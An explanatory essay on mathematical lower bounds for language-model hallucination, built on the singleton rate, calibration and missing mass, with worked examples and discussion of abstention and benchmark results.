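This guarantee bounds only the absolute error. If the true missing mass were 0.01%, an estimate of 0.5% would satisfy the guarantee despite being fifty times too high. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator of the missing mass has a small relative error for every distribution. This matters little for the theorem, because a missing mass that small would force hardly any hallucination.

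Even a corpus drawn from the whole web can contain many facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala point out that the facts that come to mind are the well-known ones, while the minutes of public meetings are full of facts that nobody repeats. Developers also remove duplicate documents before training, which reduces repetition. And where frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies do, a constant fraction of the items often appears exactly once, however large the corpus grows.

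### The bound

Let q be the model's probability for each statement, p the source's, and H the set of false statements. Let n be the number of training documents and R the number of false statements for each true one. In its simplest form the theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − ε,

$$q(H)\;\ge\;\text{singleton rate}\;-\;\text{Mis}(q,p)\;-\;\frac{3}{\varepsilon R}\;-\;\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\varepsilon)}{n}}$$

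The left side is the hallucination rate, the share of the model's statements that are false. The singleton rate estimates the missing mass, and the last term allows for the error in that estimate. Miscalibration, defined earlier from groups of statements, lowers the bound by the same amount. The term with R allows for guesses that happen to be right.

The next table shows the result for a billion documents, a singleton rate of 50%, perfect calibration and 99% confidence. In the first column, there are a million falsehoods for each fact, as there would be if a lunch could combine any of 1,000 dishes with any of 1,000 restaurants. In the second, there are 364, the number of wrong dates for a person's birthday.

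| Term | A million falsehoods per fact | 364 falsehoods per fact |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 50% | 50% |
| Allowance for lucky guesses | 0.03% | 82% |
| Allowance for estimation error | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Guaranteed hallucination rate | 49.95% | none |

The theorem guarantees a hallucination rate almost as high as the singleton rate for the lunches, but at this level of confidence it guarantees nothing for birthdays, the standard illustration of the theory. At 90% confidence, the allowance falls to 8.2% and the guaranteed rate is 41.7%.

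With realistic amounts of data, the allowance for estimation error is negligible, as Miao and Kearns (2025) say in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They say the same of the allowance for lucky guesses, but that allowance depends only on the kind of fact and the confidence required, so more data does not reduce it. The large allowance for birthdays comes from one crude step at the end of the proof.

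### Why it is true

For any particular world, a program that happened to have the true statements written into it would never make a mistake. The theorem has to exclude such luck, so Kalai and Vempala treat the world itself as random. In their model, the true statements and how often the source makes each one are first drawn at random, and the source then produces the training data.

The proof reverses this order. It takes the training data as given, then draws the world at random from those that could have produced the data. Either order gives the same probability to each pair of world and training data. But the model depends only on the training data, so in the reversed order its probabilities are fixed before the draw determines which unseen statements are true.

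Let U be the set of unseen statements and F the set of true ones. Since the training data are all true, every false statement is unseen. The hallucination rate is therefore the probability the model gives to unseen statements, minus whatever part of it happens to land on true ones:

$$q(H)=q(U)-q(F\cap U)$$

Now let $\bar p$ be the source's distribution after averaging within the model's groups, which is what a perfectly calibrated model with those groups would use. The miscalibration is the largest amount by which q and $\bar p$ can differ on any set of statements, so

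$$q(U)\;\ge\;\bar p(U)-\text{Mis}(q,p)$$

Combining the two lines gives

$$q(H)\;\ge\;p(U)-\text{Mis}(q,p)-\big[p(U)-\bar p(U)\big]-q(F\cap U)$$

The first two terms on the right are the result we want. The other two account for ways a calibrated model might hallucinate at a rate below the missing mass, and the rest of the proof shows that both terms are small on average.

The last term, $q(F\cap U)$, is the probability that the model produces an unseen fact by a lucky guess. However the model distributes its probability over unseen statements, the expected share it gives to true ones is at most the chance that the most likely unseen statement is true. In the world of 10,000 statements, if the 100 unseen facts are chosen at random from the 9,900 unseen statements, this limit is 1.01%.

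An example illustrates the term in square brackets. Suppose the model gives one unseen statement the same probability as the 100 seen facts, and that this statement is true and makes up 10% of what the source produces. The resulting group of 101 statements has 90% of the source's probability. Averaging over the group leaves the unseen statement with 0.9% and moves the other 9.1% to the seen facts. A calibrated model with these groups would produce unseen statements less often than the missing mass suggests, but to get this benefit it has to pick out a true statement it never saw. Kalai and Vempala show that the expected benefit is at most the number of seen facts times the highest expected probability of any unseen statement. In the example that is 100 × 0.2/9,900, or 0.2%.

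Together these two limits give what the paper calls Theorem 1. With O for the set of seen facts,

$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(p(U)-\text{Mis}(q,p)-q(H)\big)_+\Big]\;\le\;\max_{y\in U}\Pr[y\in F]\;+\;|O|\,\max_{y\in U}\mathbb E[p(y)]$$

The plus sign means negative values count as zero, so the left side is the average amount by which the hallucination rate falls below the missing mass minus the miscalibration. In the example, the right side is 1.2%, so any calibrated model in that world hallucinates at least 18.8% of the time on average, whatever algorithm produced it.

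If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency, each of the two terms on the right is at most 1/R, so the average shortfall is at most 2/R. For birthdays that is about half a percentage point. To turn this average into a guarantee, Kalai and Vempala use Markov's inequality, under which a quantity that is never negative exceeds t times its average with probability at most 1/t. Because the inequality assumes nothing else about the quantity, 99% confidence requires raising the allowance from 2/R to 300/R. This crude step leaves birthdays without a guarantee. The 2025 version by Kalai and colleagues, which assumes that the answers to different questions are independent, subtracts only 2/364 for birthdays even at 99% confidence.

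### A model that reaches the bound

Kalai and Vempala show that, in general, nobody could prove a much higher lower bound on the hallucination rate. They construct a calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate.

Their algorithm memorises every fact in the training data and counts the singletons. If the singleton rate is 20%, it divides 20% of its probability equally among the unseen statements and the other 80% equally among the seen facts. Its hallucination rate cannot exceed 20%, because only the unseen statements might be false. Its miscalibration is at most the difference between the singleton rate and the true missing mass, and that difference is tiny for a large sample. With the right estimate of the missing mass, the algorithm produces the first model in the table of 10,000 statements.

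Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that the algorithm is neither efficient nor a good language model. It gives Einstein's birthday and a stranger's the same probability if it has seen both. Its purpose is to show that calibration alone cannot force a hallucination rate above the missing mass. Real models may hallucinate much more, since they also make errors for other reasons.

### What the singleton rate does not mean

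The facts a model gets wrong need not be the ones it saw only once. Kalai and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. It is easy to misread this as meaning that the two groups contain the same birthdays.

The errors the theorem predicts concern birthdays missing from the training data, not the singletons, which the theorem uses to estimate how much is missing. The algorithm that reaches the bound memorises every singleton and never confuses one with a falsehood. The appendix of the 2025 paper likewise points out that a model that memorises the answers in its training data can answer those questions perfectly.

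Good's paper has separate formulas for the two quantities. The probability that belongs to species never seen is about n₁/N, while the probability that belongs to all the species seen exactly once is about 2n₂/N, where n₂ is the number of species seen twice. In the ten birthday sentences, only Curie's birthday appears twice. The strangers' three birthdays therefore account for an estimated 20% of future birthday sentences, and birthdays nobody has mentioned yet account for 30%. (With so few observations both figures are very rough, and Good recommends smoothing the counts before using them.)

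If somebody duplicated every document in the corpus, no fact would appear exactly once, so the singleton rate would drop to zero, but the data would leave out just as much as before. The rate would fail as an estimate of what is missing because the documents would no longer be independent draws from the source.

A real model may well do badly on facts it saw once, because it did not learn them or has no room to store them. That would be a second cause of error, in addition to the one in the theorem.

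### What happens when the conditions fail

The theorem assumes that the training data are true, that each document contains at most one fact, that falsehoods greatly outnumber facts, that the unseen statements look alike, and that the model writes without a prompt. The result is stronger without some of these assumptions but may not hold without others.

#### True training data

Errors in the training data should lead to more hallucination. The proof covers only falsehoods that are absent from the training data, so any that the model learned from the data are additional. Kalai and colleagues describe these as "garbage in, garbage out" and do not think they need a formal treatment.

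As Das and Srivastava explain, the theorem counts a statement as a fact if the source can produce it, and as a hallucination otherwise. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, a myth that appears in Wikipedia would count as a fact, and a true statement missing from it would count as a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala say that one could define the true statements independently of the source without changing the results, though this would require more notation.

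#### One fact per document

This condition simplifies the counting because each document is then one independent draw of a fact. Kalai and Vempala expect the argument to extend to documents with several facts, but they also list the condition as a possible weakness, since a model might hallucinate less if seeing facts together helps it learn them. Facts can also overlap. A sentence saying that someone had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday gives the model two facts, because it implies that the person has been to that restaurant.

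Longer documents would make errors more noticeable even if the error rate per statement stayed the same. If a model wrote biographies of ten statements each, and each statement independently had a 19.8% chance of being false, 89% of the biographies would contain at least one falsehood.

The sampling assumption is also unrealistic because real documents copy one another and the world changes while people write about it. Kalai and Vempala accept both points and reply that they chose an ideal, static setting to show that hallucination occurs even there. That is a fair defense of their claim that the effect exists, but it leaves open how well a singleton count from a real corpus estimates the missing mass.

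#### Far more falsehoods than facts

Without this condition, guesses are often right. Suppose that 5,000 of the 10,000 statements were true instead of 200, with everything else unchanged. The calibrated model would still put 20% of its probability on the 9,900 unseen statements, but 4,900 of those would be true. It would therefore hallucinate about 10% of the time instead of 19.8%. The formal bound would guarantee nothing, because with one falsehood per fact, its allowance for lucky guesses exceeds 100% at any level of confidence.

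Statements with several independent details easily meet the condition, because each detail multiplies the number of ways to be wrong. A reference to an article has a title, a list of authors, a journal and a year, and there are vastly more plausible combinations of these than there are articles. Near misses, such as a correct reference with the wrong middle initial, are harder to handle. Kalai and Vempala suggest leaving them out of the set of statements.

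#### Unseen statements that look alike

Kalai and Vempala call this condition regularity and consider it the most important. Given the training data, every unseen statement must be equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in the source.

This does not require all facts to be equally common. In one of the paper's example worlds, the true statements are chosen at random and then assigned frequencies from a power law in random order, so the most common fact might be ten times as common as the tenth. That world is perfectly regular because the data contain no evidence about which unseen statements are true or which of the true ones are common.

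Lunches satisfy only a weaker version. If each person has one lunch a day, learning what somebody ate on Tuesday rules out every other statement about that lunch, so some unseen statements are certainly false and the rest are slightly more likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala allow for this with a number r, which limits how many times more likely the most likely unseen statement can be than the average one. The allowance for lucky guesses is multiplied by r. If the source mentions all lunches equally often, r is roughly the number of lunches divided by the number still unseen. With half of them unseen, r is 2 and the allowance in the first column of the table rises from 0.03% to 0.06%. The allowance becomes a problem only when almost every lunch is in the data.

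Without the second part of the condition, a single unseen fact could carry a large share of the missing mass, and the best limit that Kalai and Vempala can prove on the loss from averaging grows with the size of the corpus. The allowance is then n times as large. With a billion documents and a million falsehoods per fact, it would be 300,000, and anything above 1 makes the bound useless. As Das and Srivastava point out, someone who saw only this version might hope to eliminate hallucination by collecting enough data. With both parts of the condition, more data would not do this unless they also reduced the missing mass.

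Regularity fails when the data contain a pattern. Some people eat the same lunch every day, and a model that has learned this can predict tomorrow's. Kalai and Vempala say that r would then be prohibitively large and that models might hallucinate less. In the world of 10,000 statements, suppose a pattern narrowed the 100 unseen facts down to 200 candidates. A calibrated model could spread its 20% evenly over those candidates, and it would then hallucinate 10% of the time and state a new truth 10% of the time.

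Uzunoglu and colleagues base a theory of scientific discovery on this exception. They note that under the original conditions no algorithm could be expected to discover anything, because almost all of the probability it gives to unseen statements must land on falsehoods. Science is different because existing knowledge makes some untested hypotheses more plausible than others. They therefore add a "frontier" of candidates, each of which has a probability between α and β of being true, and prove that

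$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\;\le\;\frac{\text{expected discoveries}}{\text{expected hallucinations on the frontier}}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

When every candidate has an even chance of being true, as in the example with 200 candidates, a model should produce one falsehood for each discovery. A better ratio requires candidates that are more likely to be true, which means less ambitious science. So a pattern in the data reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it, unless the pattern determines which candidates are true.

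#### No prompt

The theorem's hallucination rate is the share of false statements among everything the model writes unprompted, not the share of questions it gets wrong. The calibrated model in the example is right 80% of the time because it mostly repeats common facts. Of its other statements, 99% are false, and a user who asked only about obscure lunches would get only statements of that kind.

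Kalai and Vempala observe that prompts can raise or lower the hallucination rate. If every prompt were a complete document, the model could stop immediately and would never be wrong. But the prompt "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named" has no true continuation, so a model that supplies names will hallucinate every time. The 2025 version of the theorem covers prompts and replies such as "I don't know".

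### Facts that need not cause hallucination

Kalai and Vempala apply the bound separately to each kind of fact, using that kind's own singleton rate and miscalibration. With k kinds, the allowance for lucky guesses is k times as large. The theory therefore predicts very different hallucination rates for different subjects. If half of all posts about lunches describe a lunch that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes.

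For publications, the predicted rate is close to zero. Authors want people to find their work, so even an uncited paper tends to appear on its author's CV, on a university web page and in several indexes. Only papers from the last day or so are likely to appear only once. Invented references therefore need another explanation, such as the limited capacity mentioned earlier. Kalai and Vempala add that even a database built only from the training data could help here, because the data already contain the correct references. It would not help with lunches that the data never mentioned.

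Kalai and Vempala also exclude arithmetic and other systematic facts from the theorem, so it does not imply that a calibrated model must hallucinate about them. People know that they may make up a new inequality if it is correct, but not a new book title. Kalai and Vempala think a language model might learn the same distinction, and that this could be a step towards turning a calibrated model into a truthful one.

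The argument also does not apply when a model summarises or translates a text and adds things that are not in it. The text contains the information needed to catch the error, so a program that could compare the output with the text could discard faulty outputs. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for these errors, and they note that OpenAI reported that GPT-4 reduced them more than it reduced errors about the outside world.

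## Prompts, unanswerable questions and the rarity of "I don't know"

Kalai and Vempala's 2024 theorem concerns a model that writes without a prompt and has no way to decline. In practice, people ask language models questions, and a model can reply "I don't know". In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to cover prompts and replies of this kind. Their proof links invented facts to the older machine-learning problem of telling valid examples from invalid ones.

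### The Is-It-Valid task

Every plausible text a model might produce belongs to one of two sets, the valid texts V or the errors E. For hallucination, an error is a text that contains at least one falsehood. In Kalai and colleagues' Is-It-Valid task, a program has to decide which set a text belongs to. Half of the texts come from the source of the training data, which is assumed to produce only valid texts. The other half are errors picked at random with equal probability.

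Any good program can learn the spelling patterns that "Greatings. How kan eye help?" breaks. Spotting the error in "There are 3 L's in SPELL" requires a program that can count letters. The paper labels "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" an error and "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" valid, but nothing in the sentences themselves distinguishes them.

Developers don't train language models on this task, but any language model can be turned into a program that performs it. Look up the probability the model gives to the text, and call the text valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. (A model that produced nothing but errors, all equally often, would give each one exactly this probability.)

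Let m be the share of texts that this program puts in the wrong set. The theorem is

$$q(E)\;\ge\;2m-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The left side is the model's error rate. The last term, δ, is the calibration gap at this threshold, and the rescaling argument gives reason to expect it to be small after pre-training. The factor of two is there because blindly guessing whether a text is valid is wrong only half the time, whereas a model that cannot tell valid texts from invalid ones produces errors almost all the time.

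The earlier world of 10,000 statements, 200 of them true, shows how the inequality works. Here |V|/|E| is 200/9,800, or 2.0%.

| Model | 2m | δ | Guaranteed error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, knows the seen facts | 20% | 0 | 18.0% | 19.8% |
| Only repeats seen facts | 20% | 0.20 | none | 0% |
| Rarely goes beyond seen facts | 20% | 0.19 | none | 0.99% |
| Gives every statement the same probability | 100% | 0 | 98.0% | 98% |

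The first three models yield the same program, which classifies the seen facts as valid and everything else as an error. It misclassifies the unseen facts, which make up 20% of the source's output. Only the calibration gap distinguishes the model that must hallucinate from the two that don't have to.

### The proof

Let A be the texts above the threshold and B the rest. The program makes a mistake on every error in A and every valid text in B. Half of its texts are random errors and half come from the source, so

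$$2m=\frac{|A\cap E|}{|E|}+p(B)$$

The model gives each error in A a probability above 1/|E|, so it produces those errors at least as often as the first term requires:

$$q(A\cap E)\;\ge\;\frac{|A\cap E|}{|E|}$$

The model also produces texts from B with a probability of at least p(B) − δ. Some of these are valid, but there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The errors in B therefore satisfy

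$$q(B\cap E)\;\ge\;p(B)-\delta-\frac{|V|}{|E|}$$

Adding the last two lines gives the theorem.

The inequality in this proof holds for every model and every error-free source, without the 2024 proof's assumption that the world is random. Randomness is needed only to show that the misclassification rate is high for a particular kind of fact.

### Prompts and replies

Kalai and colleagues extend the proof to prompts by assuming that questions follow a probability distribution and that each has its own valid replies and errors. The proof is almost the same, but the allowance |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid replies to any question divided by the smallest number of errors for any question.

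A question about a birthday has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 errors, so the allowance is 2/364, or 0.55%. Adding a single yes-or-no question to the set would reduce the smallest number of errors to one and raise the allowance to 200%. The inequality is therefore useful only when applied to one kind of question at a time.

For arbitrary facts, they assume that each question has a fixed list of possible answers, one of which is randomly chosen to be correct. Knowing the answer to one question doesn't help with any other. When a question appears in the source, it is followed by either the correct answer or "I don't know", and the chance of each can vary by question.

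A singleton is now a question that the training data answer exactly once. Replies of "I don't know" don't count as answers, though they do count towards N, the number of training examples. The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%, any model trained on this data satisfies

$$q(E)\;\ge\;\text{singleton rate}-\frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where |E_c| is the number of errors for question c.

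The proof again draws the unseen answers after the model is fixed. Suppose the model's program accepts k of the 365 dates as valid for somebody whose birthday is not in the data. It rejects the true date with probability 1 − k/365, and on average it accepts a fraction k/365 of the false ones. These two error rates add up to one, so the program does no better than a coin toss on that person, however many dates it accepts. Twice the misclassification rate is therefore at least about the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. Because the answers are independent, chance variation averages out over many questions, so the proof doesn't need Markov's inequality.

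The next table applies the theorem to birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20% and no calibration gap.

| Training examples about birthdays | Allowance for sampling error | Guaranteed hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | none |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 0.5% | 18.9% |

The theorem's lower bound on the rate of invented facts becomes positive only at about 330,000 training examples, so it guarantees nothing at 10,000. This is a limitation of the proof and doesn't mean that small training sets are safe. A calibrated model that memorised 10,000 examples with the same missing mass would still invent dates about 20% of the time.

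The second half of the theorem shows that the guarantee for large data sets can't be improved much. Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model whose hallucination rate, with 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, is at most 20.1%.

### A share of examples, not of people

The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, not the number of people. A singleton rate of 20% therefore does not mean that 20% of the people in the data appear only once.

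The singleton rate can be much lower than the share of people who appear only once. Suppose 100 million examples give birthdays. Of these, 20 million are about people mentioned only once, and the other 80 million are about a million well-known people with 80 mentions each. The singleton rate is then 20%, but 95% of the people in the data appear only once.

The hallucination rate is weighted in the same way. A floor of 18% applies when questions are as frequent as they are in the source, where well-known people dominate. If a model were asked for every living person's birthday once, most of the questions would be about people who don't appear in the data, and its answers would nearly always be wrong if it didn't abstain.

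### Why base models seldom say "I don't know"

A model that replies "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate. The theorem allows for such a model because its calibration gap, δ, is very large. If the source abstains 10% of the time and the model abstains every time, δ is 0.9.

A calibrated model replies "I don't know" about as often as that reply appears in the text in the same context. The model that Kalai and colleagues construct for the second half of the theorem matches this rate exactly. If 10% of the replies to a question in the text are "I don't know", the model also gives that reply 10% of the time, whether or not the answer was in its training data. The rest of the time, it gives the answer if it was in the training data and guesses at random if it wasn't.

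Kalai and colleagues don't measure how often people admit ignorance in training text, but it is probably uncommon, because people mostly write about what they know. Someone who doesn't know when a stranger was born rarely writes that down, and most forum readers who can't answer a question don't reply. The rate must also depend on the setting, so a base model should abstain more often when it continues a conversation than when it continues an encyclopaedia article.

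The following figures are calculated from the paper's definitions, and the paper does not report them. Suppose someone asks a calibrated model for a man's birthday that it has never seen. In one case, questions like this are answered 90% of the time in the training text, and in the other, 50% of the time. The outcome depends on whether the program samples each word or always picks the most likely one.

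| How the program picks words | Text answers 90% of the time | Text answers 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | False date 89.8%, "I don't know" 10% | False date 49.9%, "I don't know" 50% |
| Likeliest word, answers are bare dates | Always "I don't know" | Always "I don't know" |
| Likeliest word, answers are full sentences | Always a date, almost certainly false | A tie |

When the program samples, the model makes up a date almost as often as the text would have given a real one.

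If the program always takes the likeliest word, whether it abstains can depend on how the answers are worded. Suppose dates are written like "3 July". In the 90% case, the word "I", which begins "I don't know", has a probability of 10%. The dates divide their 90% among 31 possible first words, none of which gets more than 3%. The program therefore picks "I" and abstains, as it would whenever more than about 3% of the answers in the text were "I don't know".

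Now suppose answers with a date look like "He was born on 3 July". They all begin with "He", so "He" has a 90% probability of being the first word. A program that always picks the most likely word starts with "He" and must then give a date, even though "I don't know" is about 40 times as likely as any complete sentence with a date. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, which is about sampling. Always picking the most likely word changes how often each reply appears and so breaks the calibration.

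Kalai and colleagues say their analysis shows that adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text would not resolve most hallucinations. Suppose a fifth of all birthday questions are about people whose birthdays are missing from the data. If the text answers 90% of questions, whoever they are about, a calibrated model hallucinates 18% of the time. If the text answers only 50%, the rate falls to 10%, but the model also says "I don't know" half the time when someone asks for Einstein's birthday.

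Abstentions would help far more if they were concentrated on the facts the model lacks. The theorem allows for this, since the chance of an answer can differ between questions. If the training text rarely contained answers to questions about obscure people, the missing mass would be smaller and so would the guaranteed hallucination rate. But writers say "I don't know" when they lack a fact themselves, whether or not the model has it. A local historian who knows a village priest's birthday will write it down without knowing whether it appears anywhere else in the training data. Matching abstentions to the facts a particular model lacks requires testing that model first, which is done in post-training.

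### Kinds of unanswerable question

A model may have no good answer to a question for several reasons, and the theory gives a lower bound on errors for only some of them.

| Kind of question | Example | Does the theory imply errors? |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is missing from the data | A stranger's birthday | Yes, through the singleton rate |
| The answer is infeasible to compute | Decrypting a message without the key | Yes, through the general inequality |
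| The premise is false | "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" | No |
| There is no fact of the matter | Which of two moral choices is right, if that is a matter of opinion | No |
| The question leaves out something needed | A dose for a dog of unknown weight | No |
| The prompt is unlike the training text | A trick version of a familiar riddle | No, though errors are likely |

#### Answers that nobody can feasibly compute

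Kalai and colleagues imagine asking a model "What is the decryption of this message?" after training it on many encrypted messages paired with their correct decryptions. Enough examples might in principle determine the secret key, but if the cipher is secure, no feasible computation can extract it. The model then can't tell correct decryptions from incorrect ones much better than chance.

Suppose its misclassification rate is at least (1 − β)/2, where β is its advantage over a coin toss. If there are M possible messages, the general inequality gives

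$$q(E)\;\ge\;1-\beta-\frac{2}{M-1}-\delta$$

With a million possible messages and an advantage of 1%, a calibrated model gives a wrong decryption about 99% of the time. More training data would reduce the missing mass for birthdays, but it wouldn't help here unless it made the cipher breakable. As with birthdays, "I don't know" would be a valid reply, but the source in this example always gives the decryption, so a calibrated model has to give one too.

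#### False premises and questions with no fact of the matter

The theorem for arbitrary facts assumes that every question has one correct answer, so it doesn't cover a question about winged leopards. The question could be included as one that is never answered directly in the training text, but then a calibrated model would never answer it directly either, and the question would add nothing to the guaranteed hallucination rate. The general inequality still holds if every direct answer counts as an error, but it gives no reason to expect a high misclassification rate, because a classifier that has learned that leopards have no wings can reject all the direct answers.

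Models can also learn the right way to respond to matters of opinion and unsettled questions, because people often write that a choice is a matter of taste or that nobody knows whether some conjecture is true. By contrast, a question about a stranger's birthday looks just like one about a famous person's to anyone who doesn't recognise the name.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, and its results fit this distinction. The leading models did well on questions with unknown answers, scoring nearly perfectly on one set, but struggled with the other kinds. Some almost never abstained on a set of medical questions that left out necessary details.

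#### Missing context

Kirichenko and colleagues describe a question about how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The model may have learned everything relevant about the drug, but it can't work out the dose without the dog's weight. Kalai and colleagues exclude cases where the right answer depends on something outside the prompt. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. Their definition of an error depends only on the prompt and the reply, so it doesn't cover that mistake.

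#### Prompts unlike the training text

The theorem assumes that each question appears with the same frequency in use as in training. Kalai and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic and expect higher error rates when the assumption fails. They mention the question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" It has an answer, since both weigh a pound, but its unusual wording may mislead some models.

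The expectation is plausible, but they don't prove it, and the case for calibration is also weaker for unusual prompts. Log-loss is an average over the training text, so a prompt that almost never occurs there has almost no effect on it. A model that abstained on every strange question could have the same loss as one that always made something up. A base model's response to such a question therefore depends on how it generalises from ordinary questions, and most ordinary questions in text have answers. This may be why models invent details about things that don't exist, since people rarely write a question about a nonexistent thing together with a correction.

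### Errors from poor models

A high misclassification rate can also come from a model that is badly suited to the task, even if the data contain everything it needs. Kalai and colleagues treat this as a separate source of error. Let opt be the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given type can reach, at any threshold. If each question has exactly one valid reply and at least C possible replies, then

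$$q(E)\;\ge\;2\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}$$

There is no calibration term here, so these errors affect every model of that type, calibrated or not. The trigram model that has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" has an opt of 1/2, and with two possible replies it must be wrong at least half the time, however much data it is trained on.

Letter counting is a milder case. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word DEEPSEEK as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so it has no direct access to the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1 avoids this problem by spelling the word out.

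### Tests on unanswerable questions

Most tests of abstention use post-trained models, but Kirichenko and colleagues also tested two base models, the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. On average, the base models abstained on 44% and 49% of the questions that called for it. The versions Meta fine-tuned to follow instructions abstained on 66% and 64%.

Base models abstained less, as the theory would suggest, but 44% is still high if base models seldom say "I don't know". Part of the reason is that the definition of abstention includes expressing uncertainty, asking for clarification, correcting a false premise and presenting several points of view. A base model can also drift off topic without answering, and the judge, itself a language model, may have counted some of those replies as abstentions. The judge's labels matched human labels 88% of the time, but that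 check used replies from post-trained models.

The average also covers every kind of question in the benchmark, from moral dilemmas to arithmetic problems with missing numbers, and few of these resemble a question about a stranger's birthday. The result is therefore weak evidence for or against the theorem. A more informative test would be to measure how often people say "I don't know" in one kind of text, such as forum replies, and check whether a base model trained on that text abstains at the same rate.

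*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) bears on the calculation about the most likely words. It compares token scores just before a model produces its first token, setting the score of the most likely token that would begin an abstention against that of the most likely token that would begin anything else. The study tested ten post-trained models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions, always selecting the most likely token.

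The comparison matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases, so the first token almost always determines whether these models abstain. On average, the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model. The scores also differed clearly between answerable and unanswerable questions, so these models have some information about which questions they can't answer, unlike the calibrated model in the proof, which abstains at the same rate whether or not it has seen the answer. The study doesn't show whether base models also have this information or whether it comes from post-training.

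*DeclineCraft* (2026) comes closer to the theorem's case because it takes its questions from web pages written after the models' training data ends. Without search results, models denied the premise of 32.4% of these questions. Nine of the 14 model families did this more often than they said they didn't know. The benchmark counts a denial as declining to answer. But a denial is false if the question is about a real event, so a high rate of declining doesn't guarantee a low rate of hallucination.

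Results on the same benchmark suggest that many real questions are easier to guess than birthdays. GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model whose stated training cut-off predates all of those pages, attempted most of the questions and scored 19.8% accuracy. Someone guessing birthdays would be right 0.3% of the time. Facts about recent events often follow from older facts. Such facts are not arbitrary in the theorem's sense, so its bound doesn't directly apply to them.

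Even a proper abstention can contain invented facts. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks about things that don't exist, such as a "Delta Air train crash". Mistral 7B replied that this was not a widely known incident, but then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport in November 2017, which the benchmark marks as hallucinated. In a manual check of 64 abstentions, 23 made specific claims about related subjects, and 11 of those contained false or invented information. The theorem counts every "I don't know" as free of error, which is correct for the bare phrase, but about one in six of these replies added errors to it.

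## The case that saying anything new is the cause, with or without calibration

Post-trained chatbots are often poorly calibrated but still invent birthdays. Das and Srivastava therefore look for a simpler property that leads to hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's setting whether or not the model is calibrated. They call this property innovation. A model innovates if it gives any probability to statements absent from its training data. Its innovation rate, q(U), is the total probability it gives to U, the set of unseen statements.

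A developer can estimate this rate by generating statements and looking them up in the training data. That is much easier than measuring the missing mass or generative calibration.

### From innovation to hallucination and back

The argument keeps Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that the training data are true, that falsehoods greatly outnumber facts and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. It drops their assumption that unseen statements have the same expected frequency. Let K be the largest number of true statements the world can contain. In the earlier world of 10,000 statements, K is 200 and 9,900 statements are unseen.

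Any model that hallucinates also innovates. The training data are all true, so every false statement is unseen, and q(H) cannot exceed q(U).

To prove the converse, suppose a model innovates, and pick any unseen statement y to which it gives some probability. Every unseen statement has the same chance c of being true, so the expected number of unseen truths is c|U|. There are at most K truths altogether, so c is at most K/|U|. The statement y is therefore false with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, and if it is false, the model hallucinates:

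$$\Pr[q(H)>0]\;\ge\;1-\frac{K}{|U|}\qquad\text{whenever } q(U)>0$$

In the example, this probability is 98%. It concerns which unseen statements are true, given the training data, so it is the same for every training method and architecture.

A calibrated model innovates whenever any mass is missing. Missing mass means the source can produce some statement y that is not in the data. The model gives y the average source probability of its group, which is above zero because y itself contributes to it. Once the model innovates, it almost certainly hallucinates.

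Log-loss is infinite for a model that gives zero probability to something the source can produce. So if the training data leave out anything the source can produce, every model with a finite log-loss has some chance of generating something that isn't in the data, however badly calibrated it is.

These results establish only that the hallucination rate is above zero, but in practice it matters how high the rate is. Language models normally give every string of tokens at least a tiny probability, so they all innovate, and one false statement in a trillion would satisfy the theorem.

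### Scatter or spike

On average, at most a fraction K/|U| of the probability a model gives to unseen statements can land on true ones. Das and Srivastava turn this average into a guarantee with an argument like Markov's inequality. With probability at least 1 − ε,

$$q(H)\;\ge\;q(U)\left(1-\frac{K}{\varepsilon|U|}\right)$$

for any ε between K/|U| and 1. In the world of 10,000 statements, at 90% confidence, at least 79.8% of the innovation rate is hallucination. The calibrated model there innovates 20% of the time, so the guarantee is 16.0%, compared with an actual rate of 19.8%.

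The formula gives nothing at 99% confidence in that world, because ε would be smaller than K/|U|. Das and Srivastava have a second bound for such cases, which holds with probability at least 1 − K/|U|:

$$q(H)\;\ge\;\frac{q(U)}{K+1}$$

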